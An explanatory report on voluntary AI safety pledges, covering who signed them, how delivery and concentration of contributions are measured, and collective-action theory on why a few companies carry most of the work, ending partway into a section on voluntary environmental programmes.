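# Who does the work under voluntary AI safety commitments

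## What signatories promise and how their contributions are measured

Since 2023, governments and conference organisers have asked AI companies to make voluntary public commitments on safety. A company that signs one promises, for example, to test its most capable models for dangerous abilities before release, or to label the images they generate. It usually faces no penalty if it does nothing. The commitments overlap a good deal, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have joined all five of the main ones.

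Announcements of a pledge tend to lead with the number of signatories. When the UK government co-hosted an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, its press release opened with the 16 companies whose promises it had secured. About 190 organisations had signed a European code on labelling AI-generated content by the end of July 2026, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026). Researchers who later check what signatories did usually find that the work is unevenly spread. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on promises made to the US government, and the six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers. Only six of the 27 companies that promised to fight deceptive AI content in elections answered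 all three requests for a progress report, according to the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025).

This pattern may arise because some companies leave the work to others, or because some are small or make products to which the promises hardly apply. It may also depend partly on how researchers count contributions, since a different method can make the same record look much more or less equal.

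A signatory is a company that has publicly agreed to a pledge, whether or not it follows through. A contribution is anything a signatory supplies under the pledge, such as a published policy, a safety test, research, money or shared information. The core is the small group of signatories that supplies most of the measured contributions. A nominal member is a signatory that has visibly delivered little or nothing of what it pledged.

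Much of what the core supplies is a public good, meaning that others benefit whether or not they helped produce it. If one developer publishes a reliable test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, every rival can use it for free. A rival that does so while leaving others to develop such tests is free riding. But not every nominal member is a free rider. ARM signed the elections pledge, but it designs computer processors, so its lack of a policy on faked campaign videos is not evidence that it is free riding.

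### The main pledges

Five pledges supply most of the evidence on what AI companies do after signing.

| Pledge | Date | Convener | Signatories at launch | Latest count | Main promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments | July 2023 | US government | 7 | 16 | Test models before release, protect them from theft, report what they can and cannot do |
| AI Elections Accord | February 2024 | Munich Security Conference | 20 | 27 | Detect and counter deceptive AI-generated election content |
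| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | May 2024 | UK and South Korean governments | 16 | 20 | Publish a safety framework for severe risks |
| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework | February 2025 | OECD, at the G7's request | 13 companies named | 25 published reports | Answer a standard set of questions on risk management |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | July 2025 | European Commission | 26 | 21, plus xAI for one chapter | Document models, respect copyright, manage severe risks |

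Companies signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in three rounds. Seven signed in July 2023 (the privacy group EPIC, *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies*, 2023), eight more in September 2023 (the White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple in July 2024.

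The elections accord also grew after its launch. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, counted 20 signatories at the launch in February 2024. The Munich Security Conference, which convened the accord, now lists 27 companies on its page *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*. A year after the launch, the Brennan Center applied the later total to the original event, writing that 27 companies had signed at Munich.

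The Seoul pledge has the most specific deliverable of the five. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, according to the text in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). A safety framework is a company's published policy for testing its most capable models for severe risks and acting on the results. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined the original sixteen signatories in February 2025, a few days before the French summit opened.

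Companies take part in the G7 framework by sending a report to the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation that runs it, rather than by signing it. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) named thirteen companies that had committed to report when the framework opened. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. In May 2026, *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page kept by CAIDP, a policy centre that follows the scheme, still put the number of reporting organisations at 25.

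The European code is the only one of the five whose list of signatories has shrunk. Kroet (2025) reported in Euronews that it had some 26 signatories at the start of August 2025. The list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) held 28 names in April 2026 and 21 by 9 September, with xAI signed up to the safety chapter alone in both months. Eight names disappeared, including Lawise, Humane Technology and Cyber Institute, and one was added. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI all stayed. The number of full signatories fell by a quarter, though it is far from clear that the code shrank as much by any other measure. The code also differs from the other pledges because the EU's AI Act imposes the underlying duties on signatories and non-signatories alike, even though signing is voluntary.

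### Breadth, delivery and depth

The participation rate measures the breadth of a pledge, that is, how many of the relevant companies have signed:

participation rate = signatories ÷ relevant companies

The participation rate for the safety chapter of the European Commission's code depends on which companies count as relevant. The Commission notes that the chapter concerns only the small number of providers with the most advanced models, so the length of the code's signatory list reveals little about participation among them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve developers, which make one workable list of relevant companies. The Commission's page lists seven of them as signatories to the safety chapter (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI), a participation rate of 58%. Meta and Nvidia are among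 the five not listed. If Alibaba and DeepSeek also count as relevant, the rate drops to 50%. Neither has signed the Seoul pledge or published a safety framework, so a list of companies with frameworks necessarily excludes them.

The delivery rate is the share of signatories that did a specified thing they had promised:

delivery rate = signatories that did it ÷ all signatories

A pledge with eight promises therefore has at least eight delivery rates, and each rate needs a date. For example, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 of the 20 Seoul signatories as having published a safety framework by the end of 2025, a delivery rate of 60%. METR is a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

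Publishing a framework is a yes-or-no matter, and two frameworks can differ enormously in what they bind a company to do. A depth score tries to capture that difference. Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, built theirs from 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. For each criterion they gave a company between 0% (the framework never mentions the matter) and 100% (it meets the highest possible standard), and they marked down phrases such as "may consider". They then took a weighted average:

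depth score = sum of (weight × score) ÷ sum of weights

The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight. Anthropic scored 26% on identifying risks, 21% on analysing them, 41% on treating them and 49% on governance, for an average of 34%, the highest of the twelve companies. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores do not simply reflect an impossible standard.

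Such a score depends heavily on what material the scorers consider. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks and gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, a rating site that also considers research output and other practice, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42, an Emirati company, write the framework that came third.

Stelling and colleagues score frameworks by their distance from an ideal. These scores also don't measure depth in the strict sense, which is how far a pledge requires a company to go beyond what it would have done anyway, so a company could score well without having changed anything since signing.

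### Measuring concentration

Participation, delivery and depth can all be reasonably high even when two or three companies do most of the work. Three further measures describe how unequally the work is divided. Suppose *n* signatories contribute amounts x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, ranked from smallest to largest, which add up to T.

The top-k share is the share of all contributions made by the *k* largest contributors. It is easy to understand, but it does not show how the rest is divided.

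The Gini coefficient, which economists use mostly for incomes, takes in every member:

G = 2 × (1·x₁ + 2·x₂ + … + n·xₙ) ÷ (n × T) − (n + 1) ÷ n

The inequality measure is 0 when all members contribute equally. It is highest when one member contributes everything, at (n − 1) ÷ n for n members, which approaches 1 as membership grows. For ten signatories, the maximum is 0.9.

The effective number of contributors converts the distribution into a headcount. If sᵢ is each member's share of the total, then:

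effective number = 1 ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

The effective number of contributors is 10 if ten signatories contribute equally, and 1 if only one of them contributes. Competition authorities use the same sum of squares, called the Herfindahl index, to judge whether a few firms dominate a market.

If a pledge's ten members contribute 40, 30, 10, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 units, 100 in all, the two largest contributors supply 70%. For the Gini coefficient (G), the contributions are ranked from smallest to largest and each is multiplied by its rank, from 0 × 1 to 40 × 10. These products add up to 855, so G = 1,710 ÷ 1,000 − 1.1 = 0.61. The squared shares add up to 0.268, and 1 ÷ 0.268 is about 3.7, so the work is about as concentrated as if fewer than four members had shared it equally.

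If a researcher assesses the same ten companies with a checklist that caps each score at 10 points, the two largest contributors drop to 10 each and the other eight scores stay the same.

| Measure | Actual contributions | With a cap of 10 per member |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 50 |
| Top-two share | 70% | 40% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| Effective number of contributors | 3.7 | 6.6 |

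The cap leaves out half of all the work, all of it done by two companies, so capped scores hide how concentrated the work is. The White House commitments are scored this way, with thirty yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. One indicator is whether a company advances AI safety research. Apple and Anthropic both received the point, although they are at opposite ends of the table on most other measures, and a company that already had the point would score no higher if it tripled its research budget. Wang and colleagues concede that yes-or-no indicators may be reductive.

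A checklist is a reasonable way to show whether each signatory has done some minimum, which may be what a government wants to know. It also avoids a problem with measures of concentration, such as top-k shares and Gini coefficients, which is that contributions rarely come in one unit. There is no agreed way to compare a published framework, a million dollars and a warning passed privately to a competitor. Concentration measures are most trustworthy when contributions are all of one kind, such as money paid into a fund or papers published. Capping the credit each signatory can receive, as a checklist does, can lower the Gini coefficient or leave it unchanged but can never raise it, so capped scores, if anything, understate inequality.

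Nominal members, who contribute nothing, also affect some concentration measures but not others. If ten such companies join the example, the top-two share stays at 70% and the effective number at 3.7, while the Gini coefficient rises from 0.61 to about 0.8. A pledge that adds many nominal members can therefore look more unequal by the Gini coefficient even though the core members do the same work as before.

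### Four traps

Most figures on whether companies keep their commitments measure what the companies disclose. Wang and colleagues awarded a point only where they found public documentation from the company itself, so a zero may mean that the company did nothing or that it did the work without publishing it. Only one of the eight White House commitments obliges companies to publish anything. For some commitments it is sensible not to publish, since a detailed account of how a company guards its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) could help someone steal them.

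A review can just as easily credit companies with more than they did. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) accepted the companies' written claims as truthful and did not check them against outside information, according to its methodological appendix. Stelling and colleagues cite a case where such trust would have been misplaced. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers normally report such results.

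Verification, a check by someone other than the signatory that it did what it reports, is missing in both directions. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds that the leading laboratories define what safety means, judge whether they have met their own standard and interpret the results. Publishing more has not solved this. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have fuller frameworks than before, but that these still sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority to decide.

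Grading companies on duties that do not apply to them also distorts their scores. Of the eight White House commitments, the one on marking AI-generated audio and images has the highest average score, at 92%. But half of the sixteen companies received full scores because they developed no models that produce audio or images. The other eight averaged 84%. The same problem can lower a score, as when a company that hardly develops models loses points for failing to protect model weights.

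When a commitment did not apply to a company, the Brennan Center entered "not applicable" and left it out, as it did with ARM on content policies. That seems the better practice, but the Center also accepted a company's own statement that a commitment did not apply, which lets a reluctant signatory shorten its list of duties.

Sometimes the difficulty comes from a pledge's scope. The Seoul commitments cover only frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A signatory whose models lag well behind can do very little without breaking the commitments, and it is debatable whether it must still produce a framework. The White House commitments of July 2023 covered only models more powerful than any then released. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's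 own best, because otherwise a company behind the leaders could have signed without having any model in scope.

Companies that never report are easily left out of the denominator. The Brennan Center included them and rated their commitments as not met. Assessing only the companies that filed would have removed 65.5% of its "not met" ratings. In the ten-member example, leaving out the three smallest contributors lowers the Gini coefficient from 0.61 to 0.49, which makes the work look more evenly shared even though nobody has done any more of it.

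The number of companies that don't respond also depends on who asks. About 85% of the elections signatories gave information to Mark Warner, then chair of the US Senate's intelligence committee, while 12 of 27 answered the Brennan Center. Non-response is hard to measure for the G7 framework because its record includes only companies that have reported, and there is no list of companies that might have reported, apart from the thirteen named at the launch.

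Counting silence as failure fits poorly with the earlier point that quiet companies may be doing the work. A range reflects this uncertainty better than a single figure. If all twelve companies that answered the Brennan Center had kept a given promise, the share of companies that kept it would be between 44% and 100%, depending on what the other fifteen had done.

The hardest error to correct is crediting a pledge with what a company would have done anyway. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already released detailed safety policies before they signed at Seoul, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) records. Without those three, the pledge can claim at most nine new frameworks from seventeen companies, or 53%. That figure is a ceiling, because some of the nine might have published without any summit. Anthropic and OpenAI also have the two highest depth scores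 in the assessment by Stelling and colleagues, so the best frameworks written under the Seoul pledge come from companies that needed no pledge to start writing them. (They have revised them since, and the pledge may have had some part in that.)

The White House scores are open to similar doubts. All sixteen companies reported what their models can do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since a developer that wants customers will describe its product. They also suspect that the earliest signatories score well because their business practices already fitted the commitments.

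To separate the effect of a pledge from this kind of selection, a researcher would compare how much signatories changed after signing with how much similar companies changed without signing. The pledge might explain the difference between the two changes. The calculation is simple, but it requires a reasonable number of comparable companies outside the pledge. Most of the large developers signed the Seoul pledge, and the prominent absentees that Stelling and colleagues name, Alibaba and DeepSeek, are both Chinese companies that face different laws and public pressure from most signatories.

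## Why a few members can end up carrying most of the cost

Long before AI companies signed safety pledges, economists and sociologists asked why some members of a group provide what all members benefit from. They mostly studied military alliances, trade unions and treaties. Much of what they found also applies to AI companies, but the comparison is complicated by the fact that these companies compete with one another for customers.

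### Olson's argument and the NATO allies

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that people with a shared interest will not necessarily act together to further it. A member of a large group who works for the common good bears the whole burden of that work but receives only a small part of the benefit. Each member therefore does better by leaving the work to others, and if they all reason this way, nobody does it. Olson made exceptions for small groups and for groups with some means of coercion. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom notes that his argument soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

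The main AI pledges have between 16 and 27 members. In a group that small, one member may gain enough from its own effort for it to be worthwhile even if nobody else helps. Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira explain in *A Theory of the Critical Mass. I* (1985) that members with a very large interest in the good will provide it whatever the others do, and that the others, knowing this, contribute nothing. Olson called this result the exploitation of the great by the small.

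Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, applied the idea to NATO, where deterring an attack protects every ally, whichever of them pays for the troops. They imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, which are alike except that Big Atlantis has twice the population and twice the income. Suppose Big Atlantis also pays for twice as much defence, its proportionate share. One more unit of defence would cost either country the same, but it is worth twice as much to Big Atlantis. So either Big Atlantis wants to buy more or Little Atlantis wants to buy less, and Big Atlantis ends up paying more than its proportionate share.

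The NATO figures for 1964 fit this prediction loosely. The United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence and Luxembourg spent 1.7%. Across the 14 members that Olson and Zeckhauser tabulated, the rank correlation between the size of a country's economy and the share it spent on defence was 0.49, where 1 would mean the two rankings match exactly. The correlation is statistically significant but leaves much of the variation in spending unexplained.

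Their figures also help to separate the effect of free riding from that of size. They imply that the United States accounted for about 71% of the allies' combined defence spending. But it also had 60% of their combined national product, so most of the concentration reflects the size of its economy. Only the remaining 11 percentage points need an explanation like Olson's, and European allies have long replied that much American defence spending serves purposes outside Europe. The same comparison is useful for AI pledges. If one company supplies half of the shared safety research and also employs half of the researchers, its share is not evidence that the others are free riding.

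Portugal does not fit the pattern in the NATO data. It had the second-smallest economy but spent the second-highest share on defence (7.7%). Olson and Zeckhauser point out that Portuguese forces were suppressing an independence movement in Angola, a national goal unrelated to NATO. Leaving Portugal out raises the correlation from 0.49 to about 0.73. Excluding a country after the fact is not a fair test of a theory, but it shows how much a private motive can change a member's contribution.

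### A model with three companies

Suppose three AI companies, A, B and C, all benefit from their total safety effort, G. A company with stake v gains 2v√G and pays 1 for each unit of effort it supplies. The stake represents all the harm a serious accident would do to the company, such as lost sales, lawsuits and new regulation. The square root makes returns diminish, so quadrupling total effort only doubles the benefit.

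When the total effort is G, one more unit is worth v/√G to a company with stake v. The company wants the total to grow until another unit is worth only what it costs, which happens at G = v². With stakes of 9, 3 and 1, A wants a total of 81, B wants 9 and C wants 1. Once A has supplied 81 units, B and C have no reason to add any.

B could offer to supply 9 units and leave A to supply 72, but B would not keep to that offer. At a total of 81, B's last unit costs 1 and is worth only 3/9, or 0.33, to B. B would therefore cut back, and A would fill the gap until it was again supplying all 81.

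One more unit is worth 13/√G to the three companies together, so their joint optimum is 169 units, more than twice what A supplies. Olson and Zeckhauser show that an alliance can reach its optimum if members split the cost of each extra unit in proportion to their benefit from it. If A pays 9/13 of every unit, B pays 3/13 and C pays 1/13, each company wants 169 units.

| Company | Stake | Total it wants | Effort it supplies | Net gain if each decides for itself | Net gain if they split the cost of 169 units by stake |
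|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 117 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 0 | 54 | 39 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 18 | 13 |
| All three | 13 | 169 | 81 | 153 | 169 |

B and C would both lose from the proportional split, even though the companies gain 16 overall. They have no reason to accept it unless A compensates them, which A could do and still come out ahead. The joint optimum counts only the companies' own gains, but the public also benefits from preventing accidents. Including that benefit would raise the optimum well above 169.

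In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian shows that when each extra unit of effort costs a member the same as the last, the member with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work. If B could produce a unit of effort for 0.25, it would want a total of 144 units and would do all the work, although its stake is a third of A's. A company that does nearly all the work may therefore be the best at it rather than the one that cares most about it.

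Competition can also raise A's costs. Olson and Zeckhauser observe that allies usually want more members and lose when one drops out, whereas a firm often gains when a rival goes bankrupt. If A's safety work lets B release products sooner and take A's customers, the lost business is part of A's cost of doing that work. Raising A's cost from 1 to 1.5 per unit cuts its effort from 81 to 36, and B and C still supply nothing.

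The result that one company does everything is too extreme to take literally, because contributors often benefit privately from their own effort. Suppose that customers ask to see test results, so that each company's first 10 units of effort are worth supplying for the private benefit alone. B and C then supply 10 units each and A supplies 61. A's share drops from 100% to 75%, but the total stays at 81. If instead every unit gave the company that supplied it a private benefit of 0.1, A would raise the total to 100 and the other two would still do nothing. Olson and Zeckhauser expected private benefits to reduce both the imbalance and the shortfall. In this example, they reduce only the imbalance when they stop at 10 units, and only the shortfall when they apply to every unit.

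Rising costs also spread the work. If the cost of an extra unit of work rises in proportion to how much a company already does, the three companies contribute 69%, 23% and 8% of the total, in proportion to their stakes. This is probably closer to how safety teams work, since a company can't quickly double the size of a good one. It also produces a core of large contributors while every company still does some of the work.

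Olson and Zeckhauser mention one case where members would not cut back at all. In an all-out war, a country may put everything it gains from its allies' help into more defence. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 even as American forces joined the Allied side. AI companies might behave similarly if they all came to see an accident as imminent, but nothing in the model would cause them to see it that way.

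The order of decisions also matters. If A could irrevocably commit to doing nothing before B decided, B would supply its 9 units and A would gain 54, less than the 81 A gains by doing the work. If B's stake were 5, however, B would supply 25 units and A would gain 90 by doing nothing. Total effort would then drop from 81 to 25. Under Varian's analysis of sequential decisions, two leading companies with similar stakes have more reason to wait for each other than a clear leader has to wait for a small follower.

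### The smallest group worth joining

With many safety promises, a company either does what it promised or doesn't, with little in between. Schelling (1973) studied choices of this kind in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*. He used k for the number of people who must cooperate before the cooperators are better off than if nobody had cooperated.

In a hypothetical group of 20 identical companies, acting costs a company 1 and gives every company, itself included, a benefit of 0.3. A company that acts alone loses 0.7, but if all 20 act, each gains 5.

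| Companies that act | Gain to each company that acts | Gain to each company that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 5.0 | none left |

Here k is 4. Schelling noted that the members of such a group may resent the free riders, who do better, and still find it worthwhile to cooperate. But any one of the four would receive 0.9 instead of 0.2 if it quit while the other three carried on, so something besides these payoffs has to hold the group together.

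Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, supplied that element in a model of treaties. Each country decides for itself whether to join, and the members then decide jointly whether to act. Applied to the 20 companies, his reasoning runs as follows:

- **A member considers leaving.** The other three would lose 0.1 each by acting and nothing by stopping, so they stop. The company that left now gets 0, and it was getting 0.2.
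- **An outsider considers joining.** As a fifth member it would get 0.5. It is getting 1.2 where it is.

Neither move would benefit the company making it, so the group stays at four members while the other 16 companies free ride. Together the 20 companies gain 20 out of a possible 100. Because the companies are identical, the model doesn't determine which four will be members.

The agreement depends on the other three members stopping their tests when one leaves. A company that has publicly said it will test its models whatever its rivals do can't credibly threaten to stop, so the others can rely on it to keep testing. Olson and Zeckhauser saw the same problem with large allies, which value their own contribution too much to withhold it.

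Barrett also found that the largest stable groups form when there is least to gain from cooperating. If acting gave each company 0.06 instead of 0.3, seventeen of the twenty would join, but full cooperation would be worth only 4 in total instead of 100. An FAO chapter on environmental treaties raises a similar doubt about whether the 1992 climate and biodiversity conventions, each signed by about 150 countries, achieved cooperation or only recorded what countries would have done anyway.

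Barrett built his model for states and warned against extending it carelessly to firms, because firms can often write contracts that a court will enforce. The AI pledges are not such contracts, so their signatories are in a position more like that of states.

How much outsiders matter depends on the type of promise. Schelling contrasts a lighthouse with a limit on whaling. If enough shipowners pay for a lighthouse, it is worth their money no matter how many others use it for free. But if enough whalers ignore the limit, the rest cannot gain by observing it. A published safety test is like the lighthouse, while a promise to delay dangerous models is more like the limit on whaling, because companies that don't delay can undo what the others achieve.

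### Uneven contribution as a way of getting started

Sociologists who built on Olson's work came to view large contributors more favourably. Oliver and colleagues describe a neighbourhood of 1,000 homes whose school is about to close, which would reduce the value of each home by $20,000. A lawyer can save the school for $100,000. If all the owners are alike, none would pay $100,000 to save $20,000, and the school may well close even though together they would lose $20 million. But suppose a developer owns 50 of the homes. The developer stands to lose $1 million, so it pays the entire fee and comes out $900,000 ahead. Its large stake saves the school for the other owners, who pay nothing.

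In the three-company model, too, an equal division of effort can come with much less safety. If the companies shared the combined stake of 13 equally, each would want a total of (13/3)², or about 19 units. Even if they divided the work evenly, they would produce less than a quarter of the 81 units that A supplies by itself.

Oliver and colleagues call the small group that makes the big contributions a critical mass. Its effect depends on whether each additional contribution achieves less or more than the last. With diminishing returns, as in the three-company model, the critical mass provides the good and others have little reason to add to it. With increasing returns, the first contributions achieve almost nothing and later ones achieve a great deal. In their example, residents of a poor neighbourhood call city hall about a pothole. The first twenty calls raise the chance of a repair to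 1%, the next twenty to 10%, and the next twenty to 90%. In such a case, the critical mass makes the early contributions that achieve little, after which others find it worthwhile to join.

If two or three companies started a shared database of AI incidents, their reports might reveal few patterns, but the companies would settle the format and the confidentiality rules. Each later member might then find the database more useful and easier to join.

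These two versions of the theory imply different outcomes once the core has acted. The other signatories' contributions should stay flat or fall if they are free riding, but rise if the core has been covering start-up costs. Distinguishing the two requires measuring the same companies repeatedly rather than surveying them once, and even then something else may have caused a rise.

Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, also dispute the belief that large groups are worse at collective action. When the cost of a good hardly depends on how many people share it, a larger group has more resources and is more likely to contain a critical mass. A published safety test costs its developer about the same whether ten companies use it or a hundred, so members who sign but contribute little do little harm, and one new signatory may be a major contributor. They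 agree that larger groups act less often when costs rise with the number of people who share the good.

The theory doesn't easily explain why the first contributors start. Centola (2013) asks what incentive anyone has to take part before participation begins to spread. Marwell and Oliver answer that a group with very unequal resources will contain a few highly motivated, well-resourced members. That is plausible for AI, where a handful of developers have most of the money and expertise, but resources alone don't give a company a reason to spend them on safety. The formal model also assumes that all members know how much the others have already contributed, whereas AI companies leave much of their safety work unpublished.

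### When concentration does harm

How the companies' efforts combine determines whether it matters that a few of them do most of the work. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three cases in 1983, and Varian later applied them to the reliability of computer systems. The table shows these cases for companies A, B and C, with the same stakes and costs as before.

| How efforts combine | What A, B and C supply | Effort that counts | Joint optimum | Safety example |
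|---|---|---|---|---|
| They add up | 81, 0, 0 | 81 | 169 | Searching models for dangerous behaviour |
| Only the best one counts | 81, 0, 0 | 81 | 169 | Designing a reliable test for help with biological weapons |
| Only the weakest one counts | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | About 19 from each | Refusing dangerous requests that a user could take to another company |

When safety depends on the total effort, concentration of the work in a few members is mainly a sign that the total is too low. Another hour spent looking for dangerous behaviour is useful whoever spends it, so the loss is the hours that B and C don't contribute. Safety would be the same if A did all the work, provided A did 169 units.

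When only the best effort counts, it is efficient for a few companies to do the work. Once one company has produced a reliable test, a second, inferior test adds nothing. Hirshleifer found that the efficient arrangement generally leaves all of the work to the members who can do it most cheaply. It might be fair to ask the others for money, but it is not in itself a concern if few companies have written such a test.

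Concentrating effort in a few members does the most harm when the weakest effort sets the result. If nineteen companies refuse to help with an attack and the twentieth agrees, the attacker needs only the twentieth. C wants no more than 1 unit of effort, and neither A nor B gains anything by supplying more than C does. If A supplied 81 units while B and C supplied 1 each, A would account for 98% of the effort, but nobody would be safer than if A had also supplied 1.

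The weakest-link outcome in the table also has a Gini coefficient of 0, because all three companies contribute equally, but it has the lowest level of safety. A measure of inequality is therefore not enough to judge whether a pledge is working.

In this case, A would do better to spend its money on the others. If it paid for all three companies to reach 9 units, it would spend 27, gain 54 and come out 27 ahead, compared with 17 if it only matched C. For an AI pledge, that might mean giving smaller signatories free safeguards and help installing them.

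Under the weakest-link rule, pledges can be useful even without penalties. A company will match the others up to the level it wants for itself, but it may hold back if it expects them to do nothing. Varian shows that when members act in turn and can see what the earlier ones did, they settle at the highest level the least interested member will accept. Public promises might have a similar effect if companies believe them, but they would not persuade C to do more than 1 unit.

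In laboratory experiments reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer found the pattern this theory predicts, with the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most when only the best effort counted. They also observe that people free ride far less than traditional theory predicts, which is a reason not to read the zeros in the table as forecasts.

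Most real cases fall somewhere in between. In *Transnational public goods*, Arce and Sandler (2001) call a good "weaker-link" if the lowest effort has the most influence and "better-shot" if the highest does, though the other efforts still count in both cases. Refusing dangerous requests is probably a weaker-link case, since an attacker who must settle for a less capable model may get less help from it. How much less depends on how far the least careful company's model lags behind the leading models in capability.

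How many companies join matters much more in some of these cases than in others. Varian finds that as membership grows, a system becomes more reliable if reliability depends on the members' combined effort, and less reliable if it depends on the weakest member's effort. A pledge to refuse dangerous requests therefore has to include nearly every company whose models could help an attacker, whereas a pledge to design better tests can succeed with two or three capable members.

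### Why a company would sign and not deliver

In Barrett's model, a free rider stays outside the treaty, and every country that joins does what it agreed to do. He stresses that failing to join and failing to comply are separate problems. Under a voluntary AI pledge, a free rider can sign without doing the work, because signing requires very little and few people check what happens afterwards. The four active companies and the sixteen inactive ones could all appear on the same list of signatories.

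Suppose that signing brings a company a reputational benefit worth 5 units and that delivering on the promise costs 4. A company that signs and fails to deliver has a 10% chance of exposure, which would lose it 10 units. The expected penalty is therefore 1, so the company nets 4 on average if it doesn't deliver, compared with 1 if it does. Delivering is the better choice only if the chance of exposure exceeds 40%.

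A company that was already doing the work can keep the pledge at no extra cost, so it gains the full 5. The pledge therefore attracts companies that already do the work as well as companies that don't intend to start, and readers can't tell them apart from the list of signatories.

Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash, political scientists who study voluntary environmental programmes, compare them to clubs. Members share a reputation that outsiders don't have, and the club protects it by setting standards and checking that members meet them. Without those checks, the reputation becomes another public good. The companies that meet the standards build it up, and the nominal members benefit from it until customers and governments stop believing in it.

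A company may also sign in good faith and still change little. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt formal policies partly because others expect them to, and that they often keep these policies separate from their daily work. In an AI company, the policy staff might sign a pledge and write a document about it while the engineers who train and release models carry on as before.

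Other nominal members may be unable to keep their commitments at a reasonable cost. A small developer without a safety team might face a cost of 8, compared with 4 for a large developer. At a 10% chance of exposure, both would sign and neither would follow through, so their records would look identical.

If stricter checking raised the chance of exposure to 60%, a company that signed without delivering would lose 1 on average. The company that can deliver for 4 would start delivering, because it would still gain 1. The company whose cost is 8 would withdraw from the pledge, unless somebody helped it do the work more cheaply.

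## What companies did under voluntary environmental programmes

In the 1990s, many US companies had to decide whether to join a voluntary environmental programme and how much to do if they joined. Their records are much better than those of AI companies, because federal rules made factories and power plants report their emissions whether or not they belonged to a programme. Economists have used these reports to study the Climate Challenge programme for electric utilities, the Responsible Care programme for chemical companies, and the Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme on toxic releases.

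### Separating a programme's effect from who joined

A programme looks more effective than it is if it gets credit for pollution cuts that its members would have made anyway. But a programme that works may look like a failure if companies with old, dirty plants join it to get help or deflect scrutiny.

A fixed-effects model compares each company with its own past, which removes the effect of any lasting difference between members and non-members. Its estimate of the programme's effect is based only on companies that join or leave during the study, which may be few, and can still be misleading if they joined because something else had just changed.

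Another method is to find an instrument, something that makes a company more likely to join but doesn't otherwise affect the pollution under study. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early draft of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's work on Responsible Care, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Political pressure over a plant in New Jersey might make Dow more willing to join, and membership would also cover its plant in Louisiana. New Jersey politics should not directly affect emissions in Louisiana.

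Suppose that 60% of the Louisiana plants whose owners face such pressure elsewhere are in the programme, compared with 20% of otherwise similar plants. If the plants with pressured owners emit 98 units on average and the others emit 100, then:

effect of joining = difference in emissions ÷ difference in share that joined = −2 ÷ 0.4 = −5 units

The calculation is wrong if the pressure affects Louisiana in another way, for example if Dow develops a cleaner process for New Jersey and installs it everywhere. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger assume this doesn't happen much. Their statistical tests don't contradict the assumption, but such tests can't prove it.

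### Climate Challenge

The US Department of Energy and the electricity industry's trade associations set up Climate Challenge in 1994 to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. The industry hoped voluntary cuts would make regulation unnecessary, which would benefit even the utilities that did nothing. Each participant chose its own commitment for 2000 and reported on it every year. Participants faced no penalty for missing their commitments or leaving the programme.

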